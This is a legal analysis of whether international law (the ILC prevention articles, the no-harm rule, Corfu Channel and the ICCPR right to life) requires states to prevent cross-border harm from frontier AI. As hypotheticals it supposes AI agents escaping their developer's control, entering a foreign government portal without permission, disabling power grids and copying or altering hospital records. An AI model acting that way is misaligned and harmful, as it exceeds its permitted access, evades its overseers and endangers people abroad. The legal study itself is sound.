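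### Notification and consultation (Articles 8 to 11)

If the assessment indicates a risk of significant transboundary harm, the host state must notify the states likely to suffer it and send them the assessment and the information behind it, including both the raw data and its own analysis. It must then wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorise the activity. If it later learns that another state is at risk, it must then notify that state too.

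If any of the states concerned asks for consultations on preventive measures, the states must consult in good faith and look for a solution that fairly balances their interests. The states at risk have no veto. If the talks fail, the host state may authorise the activity, but it must still take the other states' interests into account, and those states keep their legal rights. The Commission reasoned that a veto would be unfair to the host state, but that the other states would be treated unfairly if the activity could proceed without consultation.

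Article 10 lists factors for the balance:

- the degree of risk, and whether the states can prevent, reduce or repair the harm
- the importance of the activity to the host state, including its social, economic and technical advantages, in relation to the potential harm elsewhere
- the risk of significant harm to the environment, and whether the states can prevent it or restore the environment
- how far the host state and, as appropriate, the state at risk are willing to contribute to the costs of prevention
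- whether the activity would remain economically viable with those costs, and whether the operator could carry it out elsewhere, by other means, or replace it
- the standards that the state at risk applies to comparable activities, and those in comparable regional or international practice

The list is open, and the Commission did not rank the factors. Several of them favour a host state with a valuable industry. According to the commentary, preventive measures should not cost so much that the activity becomes economically unviable. A state at risk could reply that mass deaths are irreparable, which counts heavily under the first factor. Its case would be weaker if it demanded safeguards abroad that it did not require of its own companies.

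Article 11 applies when a host state has not notified any other state. Another state can ask it to reconsider, but must have reasonable grounds and provide a documented explanation, because the International Law Commission did not want vague fears to trigger the procedure. If the host state still sees no need to notify, it must give its reasons in writing, and the other state can insist on prompt consultations. During the consultations, that state can also request feasible measures to reduce the risk, and the host state must, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

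### Information and its limits (Articles 12 to 14)

States must keep exchanging information for as long as the activity continues, and sometimes longer. The Commission mentions nuclear waste, which remains dangerous after a plant closes. An AI model whose weights (the numerical values that make it work) are public would present a similar problem, because copies remain in use after the developer stops working on the model.

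Article 13 also requires states to give the people whom an activity may affect, at home and abroad, relevant information about the risk and to find out what they think. If a host state cannot practically reach a foreign public directly, it may work through that public's government.

Article 14 allows a state to withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, and information concerning intellectual property. This exception is narrow. The state must still provide as much information as it can in the circumstances, such as a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. For example, a government could keep the details of a weakness in foreign banking software confidential while still disclosing that a model can exploit such weaknesses.

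### Foreign victims and Article 15

The articles concern duties between states, but Article 15 protects individuals and companies. When they seek protection or redress for significant transboundary harm, the host state may not discriminate on the basis of their nationality, their residence or the place where the injury might occur. It must give them the same access to its courts and other procedures as its own people have for domestic harm. The Commission specifies that the host state's courts may not reject a claim merely because the harm would occur outside that state's jurisdiction.

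The host state must treat foreign victims equally, but it does not have to give anyone a good remedy. If its law shields developers from claims by its own citizens, it may shield them from foreigners' claims too. Pemmaraju points out that remedies sometimes differ drastically between legal systems. Courts may keep an existing practice of requiring non-residents to deposit security for legal costs. States may also agree to replace Article 15, but only to protect the victims in another way, not to discriminate against them.

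The Commission modelled the article on a provision of the UN watercourses convention, and cites similar language in a Nordic environmental treaty and in recommendations of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. These are respectable precedents, but particular treaties and advice are weak evidence of a general custom.

### Emergencies and disputes (Articles 16 to 19)

The host state must prepare contingency plans, which according to the commentary should include early warning systems. If an emergency occurs, it must notify the states likely to suffer harm without delay, by the fastest means at its disposal, and give them all relevant information. "Without delay" means as soon as the state learns of the emergency. The six-month timetable does not apply to emergencies.

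Article 18 preserves states' duties under other treaties and customary law, so a state cannot rely on the articles to escape a stricter duty. Under Article 19, if governments fail to agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, any of them can require a fact-finding commission. They must consider its report in good faith, but it doesn't bind them. Many members of the International Law Commission opposed compulsory settlement, but there was general agreement on compulsory fact-finding because most of these disputes depend on the evidence about risk.

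### An illustration for a frontier AI model

The table below pairs the main duties with illustrative steps a host state might take over a large training run or model release. It assumes that the articles apply to frontier AI, which is disputed, and that the host state has a licensing system.

| Duty | Illustrative step |
|---|---|
| Prevention and monitoring (3, 5) | Officials find out which companies plan large training runs, set safety rules and inspect compliance |
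| Cooperation (4) | The host state works with other governments' technical experts on tests and safeguards |
| Prior authorisation (6) | The developer obtains a licence before training, and another before release or before a major change such as letting the model act on the internet |
| Risk assessment (7) | The developer tests whether the model could help to attack hospitals or make a pathogen, counting victims abroad; a public authority checks the results |
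| Notification (8) | The government sends the findings to the states at risk and waits up to six months before deciding |
| Consultation and balancing (9, 10) | A state that fears for its power grid asks for stronger safeguards or a staged release, but cannot forbid the release |
| Request without notification (11) | A state that hears of an undisclosed run presents its evidence and asks for a pause during talks |
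| Information (12, 13) | The host state reports newly discovered dangers after release and publishes a summary of the risks |
| Secrecy (14) | It withholds model weights and technical secrets, but describes the kind and scale of possible harm |
| Equal access (15) | A court that would hear a Chicago hospital's claim hears a Manila hospital's claim on the same terms |
| Emergencies (16, 17) | The government prepares plans for stopping a runaway agent and immediately warns states whose networks it may reach |

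The duty to notify fits AI badly because a model available over the internet might endanger people in nearly every state, while a smelter's fumes endanger a valley. The International Law Commission expected most activities to concern only a few states, and suggested passing information through an international organisation when many are involved. The six months that notified states may take to respond is also a long time when developers release new models several times a year. Governments could agree to give notice of a whole class of models instead of each release, since the Commission encouraged them to devise special regimes for particular activities.

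### The 2006 principles on compensation

If an accident happens despite the host state's due diligence, its victims have no claim against that state under the duty of prevention. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered this problem for deep-sea mining, in which states sponsor private contractors. It advised that a state is not liable for damage its contractor causes if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures to secure the contractor's compliance. A state that failed in this duty is liable only if the failure is proven to have caused the damage. According to Pemmaraju, the judges thought a trust fund would be useful for damage that the rules left uncovered.

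The Commission's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss address this gap more generally. A host state should ensure that victims of transboundary damage receive prompt and adequate compensation. To that end, it should make the operator of the hazardous activity liable without proof of fault. If such a law covered AI, a hospital abroad would have to prove that the activity caused its damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts might still have to decide who the operator was if one company trained the model and another ran the agent.

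The Commission reached this position after failing to agree on making states themselves strictly liable. Barboza first relied on that approach, but opponents objected that the activities were lawful. He then proposed making the operator liable without fault and the state liable only for failing to exercise due diligence. When the Commission reconsidered the subject in 1997, most governments that commented, including China, wanted it to finish the work on liability. Japan, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic were among the few that preferred to abandon it.

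The principles are weaker in law than the articles because their central provisions on compensation use "should" where the articles use "shall". The General Assembly only took note of both texts. The International Law Commission worked on the understanding that the regime would be "general and residual in character", which leaves room for more specific arrangements. It also gave the principles the same scope as the articles, so the condition about physical consequences is an equal obstacle to applying either text to AI.

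There is also little sign that their main idea, strict liability for operators, has become customary law. It is not among the duties that Pemmaraju considers customary, and the compensation in *Trail Smelter* rested on a treaty. A foreign government could reasonably criticise a host state for leaving victims of an AI accident to prove negligence, but it would struggle to show that the host state had broken international law.

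## Does the no-harm rule cover harm done through software and AI?

No international court has ruled on whether the no-harm rule covers cyberattacks or AI systems. Lawyers have argued about cyberattacks for more than a decade, and the question about AI depends on the same disagreement. Some say the rule applies to every activity on a state's territory, so it covers a new technology without new state practice. Others say states have to develop a rule for each field and have not done so for software.

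### The argument for a general duty

Courts and governments have variously called due diligence a principle, an obligation and a standard of behaviour. The international lawyers Antonio Coco and Talita Dias think the label matters little. In a 2021 article on cyberspace, they argue that states owe a "patchwork" of duties to protect each other and individuals from harm, each with its own standard of care. These include the no-harm rule, duties under human rights law and the laws of war, and the *Corfu Channel* duty, which forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

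Dias and Coco (2022) argue in *Cyber due diligence in international law*, a report sponsored by Japan's government, that duties to prevent harm apply online by default unless states agree on a special rule to the contrary. They write of the "fallacy of 'cyberspace'", since hacking needs no separate law if it is just one more way to use a territory.

Coco and Dias (2024) make the same argument about AI in *'Handle with Care'*. They wrote the chapter in July 2021, before ChatGPT, so their examples include facial recognition, disinformation and autonomous weapons but not frontier models. Their premise is that a technology-neutral obligation covers any tools people invent later.

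Coco and Dias argue that under the *Corfu Channel* duty, a state must act if it knows or should know that someone on its territory, including a private company, is infringing another state's rights. AI systems are known to fail in situations they weren't trained for, so a government should foresee harm from using them in such situations. In their example, state A lets companies on its soil use facial recognition on ethnic groups in state B, although the developers never trained the software on those groups. State A should then have known that this could undermine the rights of state B and its nationals.

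On Coco and Dias's account, the no-harm rule applies earlier because it requires only a risk of significant harm. For dangerous uses, such as AI that controls power systems in a nuclear facility, even a slight chance of malfunction calls for the utmost care. In another respect, they demand less of host states than the ICJ. They say a state breaches the rule only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim, whereas the ICJ found Costa Rica in breach without proof of significant harm.

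Dias later applied the argument to AI agents in the Partnership on AI's article for Just Security. The duty of care described there covers harm from an agent's malfunction as well as its misuse, so it can apply to damage that nobody intended. The article also treats agents that act online as subject to the UN's voluntary norms on cyberspace. It is more cautious than the 2021 chapter, however, because it uses the word "arguably", while the chapter stated without qualification that international law requires states to take care over AI.

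### Kenny's objection

According to Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, scholars such as Coco and Dias present the law they would like as the law that exists. He argues in five steps:

1. Due diligence is a standard of care and creates no duty by itself. It has to attach to a primary rule, meaning a rule that tells states what they must or must not do. In *Corfu Channel*, Kenny says, that rule was the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to sail through coastal waters.
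2. The standard differs from rule to rule, so lawyers cannot simply carry it from one field to another. In its 2007 genocide judgment, the ICJ said that the content of a duty to prevent varies between instruments, and that it was not laying down general case law for all such duties.
3. The no-harm rule is a rule of environmental law. States took years to develop it there, and in 1996 the ICJ described it as part of the law "relating to the environment".
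4. States have developed no equivalent rule for cyber operations. In 2021, a UN group of experts from 25 countries, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, agreed only on a voluntary norm. Kenny knows of no state that has defended its networks because it believed that a legal duty of due diligence required it.
5. A binding duty for cyberspace is therefore a proposal for future law.

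Kenny also rejects the idea that protective duties apply by default. He thinks it would bind states without their consent and overlooks fields that have only non-binding standards. His example is a government that fails to prevent the collapse of its banking system and so contributes to a global financial crisis.

In his view, the patchwork does not support the argument, which would still require the *Corfu Channel* duty and the no-harm rule to apply to every kind of activity. He also gives little weight to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which experts brought together by a NATO initiative stated that cyber due diligence was already binding. He objects to treating an academic manual as equal to texts that governments negotiated at the UN.

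### How well the objection holds up

Kenny's reading of *Corfu Channel* is the weakest part of his argument. Of the three principles behind Albania's duty to warn, only the freedom of maritime communication was specific to shipping, and the ICJ stated the principle on the use of territory in general terms. The Court relied on these principles because the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines applied only in wartime. Kenny takes this as further proof that due diligence needs a specific rule, but it also shows that the Court could find a duty where no treaty applied. The precedent is still weaker than its wording suggests, since Albania had not contested the principle.

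Kenny's second step has also weakened since he wrote. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ borrowed a phrase from the genocide judgment that Kenny cites against borrowing between fields. But the Court used the phrase to describe the care required by a rule it had already identified, which is consistent with Kenny's first step.

Kenny complained that Coco and Dias had no authority for a general duty beyond the *Tallinn Manual* and like-minded writing on cyberspace. Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's current project on due diligence, has since given Coco and Dias's reading some support. In September 2025, she told the Council of Europe's legal advisers that due diligence seems to exist both as a standard of conduct and as "a standalone source of primary legal obligations". She thought states' positions on cyberspace had revived it as an obligation in its own right.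 She listed as an open question which rights of other states would trigger this obligation.

A state's duty not to knowingly allow harmful uses of its territory can reasonably be read to cover software. The case is weaker for the no-harm rule's requirements of assessment, notification and consultation, which the ICJ has developed in environmental disputes. This seriously limits the rule for frontier AI, because a duty that depends on knowledge may begin too late to address a danger that nobody has yet confirmed.

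### What states have accepted

The voluntary norm that Kenny cites first appeared in 2015 as paragraph 13(c) of a report by an earlier UN expert group. Under it, states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" that involve information and communications technologies. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, summarises how the 2021 experts interpreted the norm. A state that is aware of such an act, or is notified of it in good faith, should take appropriate, feasible and reasonably available steps to investigate and stop it. The state need not monitor all activity on its networks.

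Due diligence is now listed among the voluntary norms, but earlier drafting separated norms from law less clearly. According to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026), a 2013 expert report mentioned "certain expectations regarding due diligence" together with sovereignty, human rights and state responsibility. Later groups discussed international law and voluntary norms separately. The placement of norm 13(c) supports Kenny, but the 2021 report also says that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other". The placement shows that the experts did not agree on a binding duty, but it does not show that they agreed no such duty exists.

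Even if norm 13(c) were binding, it would fit many AI accidents badly, because an internationally wrongful act normally requires conduct attributable to a state. An AI agent that escapes a private company's control is not acting for any state. The 2021 report also mentions wrongful acts by non-state actors, so it is unclear whether the norm requires state conduct.

States have taken different sides on whether the duty is binding:

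- Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation as well as a principle, as Coco and Dias record.
- Costa Rica and Ireland have relied on due diligence duties in human rights law and the laws of war. Kenny thinks that academic arguments influenced them.
- The EU's members and several other states have supported a declaration on international law in cyberspace that shows growing agreement on due diligence, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*, a summary of a UN session.
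- Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have called it a voluntary norm, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The page itself proceeds on the assumption that the duty is binding.

Kenny observes that none of the states with the most advanced cyber capabilities recognises a binding duty. Michael Schmitt, who directed the *Tallinn Manual* projects, suggested a reason in 2015. Strict rules would help protect a state's own systems but also restrict its operations against other states. Even the governments that accept a duty disagree about how much a state must know, what it must do, and how serious the harm must be.

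Recent negotiations have not settled the matter. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published national positions before the last session of a UN working group, the OEWG, in 2025, and CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* lists due diligence among the subjects they covered. The working group recalled the eleven voluntary norms in its final report. Digital Watch reports that the EU, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed that a late draft did not adequately reflect the discussions of due diligence. Canada wanted those discussions reflected even though it has not accepted that the duty is binding.

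The UN has since set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first plenary session in July 2026. One speaker at the session listed the areas of "emerging convergence" that a group of states had identified in a 2025 working paper. According to a United Nations transcript, the list included state responsibility and human rights but not due diligence. Russia pressed at the same session for legally binding agreements on information security, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). A government that wants a new treaty may think existing law leaves a gap, or it may want different rules.

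The two main host states have said little that would establish a binding duty. In comments on a UN draft, the United States described the norms of state behaviour in cyberspace as voluntary and non-binding. The Chinese foreign ministry warns in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) that AI and other emerging technologies have increased cybersecurity risks and made cyberattacks and conflicts between countries more likely. Another state could use this warning as evidence that China knew of the danger, but not that China accepts a legal duty to prevent private developers from causing harm abroad.

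### When does remote access violate sovereignty?

The *Corfu Channel* duty protects the rights of other states, so how far it covers harm done through software depends on which of those rights someone can infringe through a computer. Sovereignty is the most obvious one, but states disagree about when remote access violates it.

In 2018, the United Kingdom's Attorney General rejected the idea that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. On this view, remote access is unlawful only if it breaches some other rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. In 2019, France's defence ministry took a much stricter position, describing a state's cyberattack on French digital systems as a breach of French sovereignty. In its 2024 common position, the African Union treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state as unlawful.

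The *Tallinn Manual* experts took a middle position and looked mainly at a cyber operation's effects. They thought an operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or interferes with functions that belong to government, such as holding elections or collecting taxes. Most also counted a loss of functionality, such as when a computer needs repair before it works again. They could not agree on whether lesser intrusions violate sovereignty.

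Suppose an AI agent enters a foreign government's portal without permission, reads a few records and leaves, which is the kind of access at issue in the Medicare incident. On the British view, the entry alone would infringe no right of the foreign state, so the host state would have no duty under *Corfu Channel* to prevent it. On the African Union's view, the same entry would be unlawful if a state had carried it out. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, it would matter whether the entry interfered with the portal's work.

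The rules on sovereignty bind states, so a private developer cannot strictly violate them. Coco and Dias argue that the *Corfu Channel* duty does not require an act attributable to a state. A court could then ask whether the access would have been unlawful if a state had carried it out. The no-harm rule avoids this problem because it covers lawful activities, but it requires significant harm. A brief intrusion that damages nothing might therefore breach neither duty.

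### Does the harm have to be physical?

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. Coco and Dias say that the Commission adopted this limit for practical purposes and that the customary rule goes further. They quote its rapporteur Robert Quentin-Baxter, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to confine the topic to ecological questions. But his sentence continues "or to any other subcategory of activities involving the physical uses of territory". He was objecting to limiting the topic to only some physical uses of territory, so the passage does little to show that the rule covers non-physical ones.

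They also cite state practice on non-physical harm, such as revenue lost when a boundary is drawn, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating people. These examples offer modest support, because the nuclear example still depends on a physical hazard and the lost revenue example comes from one ICJ judge's separate opinion.

Whether the physical limit excludes AI depends on the type of harm, as four cases show.

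Suppose an AI agent shuts down a foreign power grid, and patients die when a hospital's generators fail. Both harms are physical. The host state could object that the articles require harm to result from the physical quality of the activity, and that running software has no such quality. The other state could reply that a program that operates switches changes the physical world as directly as a person who pulls a lever. This case fits the articles best of the four, especially if the agent malfunctioned. A deliberate attack by someone using the model is harder to fit, because the Commission did not regard the use of weapons in war as a consequence of storing them.

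The weapons example is an even greater problem if a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a pathogen. The deaths would be physical harm and could be far more numerous than in the first case, but they would also depend on another person's decision to make and release the pathogen after the developer had done its work. The articles might cover the terrorist's laboratory, but the laboratory could be in a different country from the developer, and the developer's host state would say that it had no control over it.

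*Corfu Channel* offers a better argument in this case, because whoever laid the mines also acted deliberately and Albania was still responsible. But Albania knew of a particular minefield. A government that knows only that some user might misuse a model knows much less, and a court might not find that it knowingly allowed the attack.

If an agent copies a million medical records from a foreign hospital, no equipment breaks and nobody is physically hurt. Coco and Dias say the no-harm rule covers the use of AI to intercept or remove private data, but the articles almost certainly do not cover it. The foreign state would do better to argue that the theft violated its sovereignty, particularly if the hospital was public. If the agent had instead altered the records and doctors had then given patients the wrong drugs, the harm would be physical, though less direct than in the power grid case.

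The articles most clearly exclude a financial crash. If AI trading programs set off a panic that bankrupts firms abroad, the losses are purely economic. Kenny's banking example suggests that customary law imposes no general duty here either. The result might differ if an AI agent disabled the computers that banks use to settle payments. The foreign state could then compare the attack to a power failure, although most of the damage would still be financial.

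### The International Law Commission's new project

The Commission may eventually clarify how far the general duty extends. In *La diligence due en droit international*, Ridings (2024) proposed due diligence as a topic for the Commission and traced it back to nineteenth-century rules on neutrality and the protection of foreigners. She describes the underlying idea broadly, as a duty to prevent the use of territory for activities that harm other states' rights and interests. The Commission made due diligence an active topic in May 2025 and appointed her Special Rapporteur. In a February 2026 lecture, she asked whether the ICJ's climate opinion had made it possible to recognise a general customary duty of this kind.

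Ridings's first report, dated March 2026, surveys the history and sets out the questions. The Commission debated it that summer. Oyarzábal (2026), a member who commented in detail in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right. He warned against using environmental law as a template for other areas of law, because some of its elements might be too closely tied to the environmental field.

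Oyarzábal suggested treating the no-harm rule as a broad foundational rule that applies beyond the environment. The duty of prevention, with its threshold of significant harm and its impact assessments, would be the version developed for environmental law. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied. If the Commission adopted this approach, the general rule could cover frontier AI without host states having to carry out the impact assessments that the ICJ requires for roads and pulp mills.

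The project is still at an early stage. As of late May, the International Law Commission's guide to the topic listed no Drafting Committee text and described the outcome as "Work in progress". The Commission adopted its report on the 2026 session on 30 July and published the final version on 14 September.

### What would show that a customary rule for AI exists?

A court could hold that the *Corfu Channel* duty or the no-harm rule covers all uses of territory, including software. Nobody would then need to prove a separate practice for AI, and the argument would move to what care a host state must take. Without such a ruling, supporters of an AI rule would have to show that states follow one and accept it as law. The most persuasive evidence would include:

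- A host state inspects or licenses frontier developers and explains that it owes this to other states. The same inspections carried out only for domestic safety would count for little.
- After an AI system causes damage abroad, the victim state accuses the host state of breaking international law. The host state defends the care it took and does not deny that it had a duty.
- Governments from several regions publish legal positions that mention AI and describe the prevention of cross-border harm as an obligation.
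- A widely supported UN resolution says that states "must" prevent such harm, and governments explain their votes in legal terms.

The United States and China are the main host states, so if both rejected the duty, it would be hard to call the practice representative, however many other states accepted it. If only the United States persistently objected, the rule might still bind China and other host states.

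A government that explicitly calls a duty existing law may believe that the duty exists or may hope to create it, and Kenny points out that outsiders often cannot tell which.

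## When has the Human Rights Committee held that a state must protect lives outside its territory?

The no-harm rule protects people abroad only through their governments, whereas the right to life belongs to individuals. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires each state to protect that right by law. The Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, has held that this duty can extend beyond a state's borders. In 2020 it found that Italy had violated the right to life of people who drowned on the high seas. In 2017 it accepted that a state may have to ensure that its companies do not impair people's rights abroad, but it dismissed the complaint, which concerned land rather than deaths.

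### Two readings of "and"

Article 2(1) of the Covenant requires a state to respect and ensure the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". On the conjunctive reading, a person must meet both conditions. A patient in Manila would have no Covenant rights against the United States, however much American officials controlled what happened to her, and nor would a man whom American soldiers held in a prison overseas. On the disjunctive reading, either condition is enough, so a state also owes duties to people abroad who are subject to its jurisdiction.

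The Committee uses the disjunctive reading. In General Comment 31 (2004), it said that states must ensure Covenant rights to everyone in their territory and to everyone subject to their jurisdiction, including anyone within their "power or effective control", such as people under the control of their troops on a peacekeeping mission. In two 1981 cases against Uruguay, it had already described jurisdiction as a relationship between a person and a state, wherever the violation takes place.

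The ordinary meaning of "and" favours the conjunctive reading. The Optional Protocol, the separate treaty that lets individuals complain to the Committee, gives the other reading some support, because Article 1 refers to individuals subject to a state's jurisdiction and does not mention territory. This isn't decisive, since a treaty about complaints does not necessarily enlarge the rights that people can complain about.

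The disagreement persists even within the Committee. In 2020, Committee member David Moore wrote that there are strong arguments for the conjunctive reading, although he did not need to rely on them in the case before him. If that reading is right, a host state owes no Covenant duty to anyone an AI system kills abroad, however foreseeable the death.

### Control over territory, people and the enjoyment of life

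A state can control people abroad by controlling the territory where they live, as when its army occupies a town, or by controlling them physically, as when its soldiers arrest a man in a foreign street. Someone harmed by a distant company's software is under neither kind of control.

*General comment No. 36*, which the UN Human Rights Committee adopted in 2018 as its reading of Article 6, sets a broader test. Under paragraph 63, a state has jurisdiction over everyone whose "enjoyment of the right to life" is under its power or effective control. This can include people outside any territory the state controls, if its "military or other activities" affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. For example, a state that fires a missile at a foreign village has power over the villagers' enjoyment of the right to life, even though it controls neither the village nor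 the villagers themselves.

Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) calls this a clarification that "arguably expands" the usual test of control over a person. "Arguably" seems too cautious, since a test that required the state to control the villagers or their village would leave them outside its jurisdiction.

The Committee cites little authority for this step, only one paragraph of its own observations on a report by the United States. It cites the same paragraph when it asks states to disclose their criteria for attacking people with lethal force, which suggests that it was thinking mainly of military strikes. The words "or other activities" cover more than military strikes, but they still refer to the state's own activities.

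Paragraph 22 requires a state to take legislative and other measures to ensure that certain activities are consistent with Article 6, expressly including those of companies based in its territory. It covers activities that take place at least partly in the state's territory, or in another place subject to its jurisdiction, and have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people outside its territory. A frontier AI developer fits this description fairly well, because it trains and releases its models from the host state even if the deaths occur elsewhere.

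Paragraph 22 sets out what a state must do about private companies, but it does not state that the people at risk abroad are subject to the state's jurisdiction. Paragraph 63 defines when people abroad are subject to that jurisdiction, but it refers to the state's activities, not a company's. A cross-reference to paragraph 22 suggests that the Committee meant the two to work together. A host state could still argue that a company's model release is not one of "its" activities, and that the victims were therefore never within its jurisdiction.

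Paragraph 22 also mostly cites the Committee's own work, including its decision about two Canadian companies and its observations on reports by Canada, Germany and South Korea. It also cites one of the UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. According to the official commentary on that principle, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad.

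Where the duty applies, its content is familiar. The UN Human Rights Committee calls it a due diligence obligation to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats from private parties, without disproportionate burdens on the state. Several features distinguish it from the no-harm rule:

- Article 6 has no threshold of significant harm, so one death can be enough.
- A state can violate the article by failing to deal with a threat to life even if nobody dies.
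- The article protects life only. A stolen medical database would fall outside it unless the theft endangered patients.

The Committee adds in paragraph 66 that states must take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to keep them from non-state actors. This could matter for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, since such a weapon could be used anywhere. But the Committee ties the duty to states' existing international obligations, so it may add little to the treaties on biological weapons.

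### Munaf and the causal chain

The phrase "direct and reasonably foreseeable" has a predecessor in *Munaf v. Romania*, the subject of the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views of the Human Rights Committee under article 5, paragraph 4* (2009). Mohammad Munaf, an Iraqi and American citizen, lived in Romania with his family. In March 2005 he went to Iraq as translator and guide to three Romanian journalists. An armed group kidnapped all four and held them for 55 days. After their release they arrived at the Romanian embassy in Baghdad. The journalists stayed, but Munaf left within hours with the multinational force in Iraq, which detained him the next day.

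In October 2006 an Iraqi court sentenced Munaf to death for his alleged part in the kidnapping. He complained that Romania had let him go without asking what would happen to him or seeking assurances. He argued that this made Romania a crucial link in the chain of events that could lead to his execution. Romania answered that he had been outside its territory and jurisdiction since he left for Iraq.

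The Committee held that a state may be responsible for a violation abroad if it is "a link in the causal chain" that makes the violation possible. The violation must be a necessary and foreseeable consequence of what the state did, and the Committee judges this by what the state knew at the time.

Munaf lost under this test. He had asked to go to the American embassy, and Romania had believed that he would only take part in a debriefing. Romania was already investigating him for the kidnapping, so perhaps it should not have been surprised when he faced charges in Iraq. But the Committee did not accept that being unsurprised by the charges meant knowing that violations would follow. By the time the Committee decided the case, an Iraqi appeal court had also annulled his sentence, which supported Romania's claim that it could not have foreseen the outcome.

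Four members thought the Committee should not have accepted the complaint. Three of them, Ivan Shearer, Nigel Rodley and Yuji Iwasawa, saw no territorial or jurisdictional connection between Munaf and Romania. They suspected the complaint was really about Iraq and the United States, neither of which had accepted the Committee's complaints procedure.

*Munaf* is useful for AI because it shows that someone else's later act does not automatically end a state's responsibility. American forces held Munaf in Iraq, and an Iraqi court sentenced him to death. But Munaf had been inside the Romanian embassy, and the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021) describe the causal test as one for cases "such as those involving extradition or deportation". In such cases, the state has control over the person before it lets the danger happen. A host state has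 usually had no contact with the people an AI model might kill.

### The shipwreck of 2013

Those later Views concern a fishing boat that left Libya on 11 October 2013 with more than 400 people aboard, mostly Syrian refugees. People on another boat shot at it, and it began to take on water. A passenger called the Italian emergency number for accidents at sea. The Italian authorities recorded his first call at 12.26 p.m., although the victims' relatives say he first called at about 11 a.m.

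The boat was 113 kilometres from the Italian island of Lampedusa and 218 kilometres from Malta, but in the area where Malta was responsible for search and rescue. Italy informed Malta at 1 p.m., and Malta confirmed in writing at 2.35 p.m. that it would coordinate the rescue. An Italian naval ship, the *Libra*, was about an hour away, and Malta asked for its help more than once. According to the relatives, intercepted telephone calls showed that the Italian navy had told the *Libra* to move away, so that Malta would not leave the rescue to Italy. The *Libra* reached the scene at 6 p.m., after the boat had capsized. More than 200 people died, about 60 of them children.

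Relatives complained against both countries. Italy argued that the sinking had happened outside its waters and its rescue area, and that Malta had formally taken charge. The UN Human Rights Committee nevertheless held that the passengers had been subject to Italy's jurisdiction, because of a "special relationship of dependency" between them and Italy. It based this relationship on the following facts and legal duties:

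- The passengers had first contacted the Italian rescue centre.
- The *Libra* was close by.
- The Italian centre had remained involved in the rescue.
- Treaties on safety and rescue at sea required Italy to respond reasonably to distress calls and to cooperate with other states' rescue operations.

Italy's decisions therefore affected the passengers directly, in a way that was reasonably foreseeable given its legal duties. The Committee added that Malta had jurisdiction over the passengers at the same time.

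On the merits, the Committee found that Italy had not shown due diligence. Italy had not clearly explained its slow response to the first calls or its delay in sending the *Libra*, and it had not refuted the claim about the order to sail away. The Committee also found that Italy had not investigated the deaths promptly. It called for full reparation and asked Italy to report within 180 days on the steps taken. Such Views are not binding, but a government may still undertake to consider them in good faith, as Canada's does in its Department of Justice's *International Human Rights Complaints*.

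According to the Border Violence Monitoring Network's *Case of A.S. et al*, the Committee accepted that Malta had jurisdiction because the boat was in its rescue area and Malta had formally taken responsibility. But the relatives had not first pursued the legal remedies available in Malta, so the Committee rejected their complaint against Malta without deciding whether it had violated the right to life.

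### The dissents

Five of the fifteen members who took part in the Italian case dissented. Yuval Shany, Christof Heyns and Photini Pazartzis argued that the majority had confused a state's ability to place people under its control with actually doing so. In their view, Italy could have sent the *Libra* earlier and taken control of the rescue, but the passengers were not under its control until it did. They also feared that the decision would blur the division of work between coastal states. They would have been more willing to accept the majority's approach in waters for which no state had taken responsibility.

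Andreas Zimmermann thought Italy had broken the law of the sea by refusing to send the ship, but he considered this separate from the question of jurisdiction under the Covenant. He warned that states might now avoid coming near boats in distress for fear of creating a relationship of dependency. Moore thought the treaty dividing the sea into rescue areas should limit Italy's jurisdiction to, at most, people in its own area.

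Critics outside the Committee also objected to its use of rescue areas. Opinio Juris' *Rescue at Sea and the Establishment of Jurisdiction* (2021), a post on an international law blog, points out that states set up these areas to coordinate searches and rescues, not as zones of jurisdiction. A boat's presence in one is therefore a weak reason to treat its passengers as within the jurisdiction of the state responsible for the area. CeDIE's *UN Human rights committee, 27 January 2021, Communication N° 3043/2017* (2021), a note from the University of Louvain, reports that people have generally welcomed the protection of those in distress at sea, but that the Committee's reasons for extending it raise questions.

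The dissenters' distinction would defeat most claims about AI. A host state can regulate a developer, order it to delay a release or make it switch off an agent. Shany, Heyns and Pazartzis would probably regard these powers as a means of protecting the victims, not as control over them.

Italy had not created the danger to the boat and could only have rescued the passengers from it. The host state, by contrast, already has the power to regulate the company where the danger from an AI model begins. The victims' families therefore have a better reason to say that the state exercised power over the victims' enjoyment of their right to life.

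### Canadian companies in the West Bank

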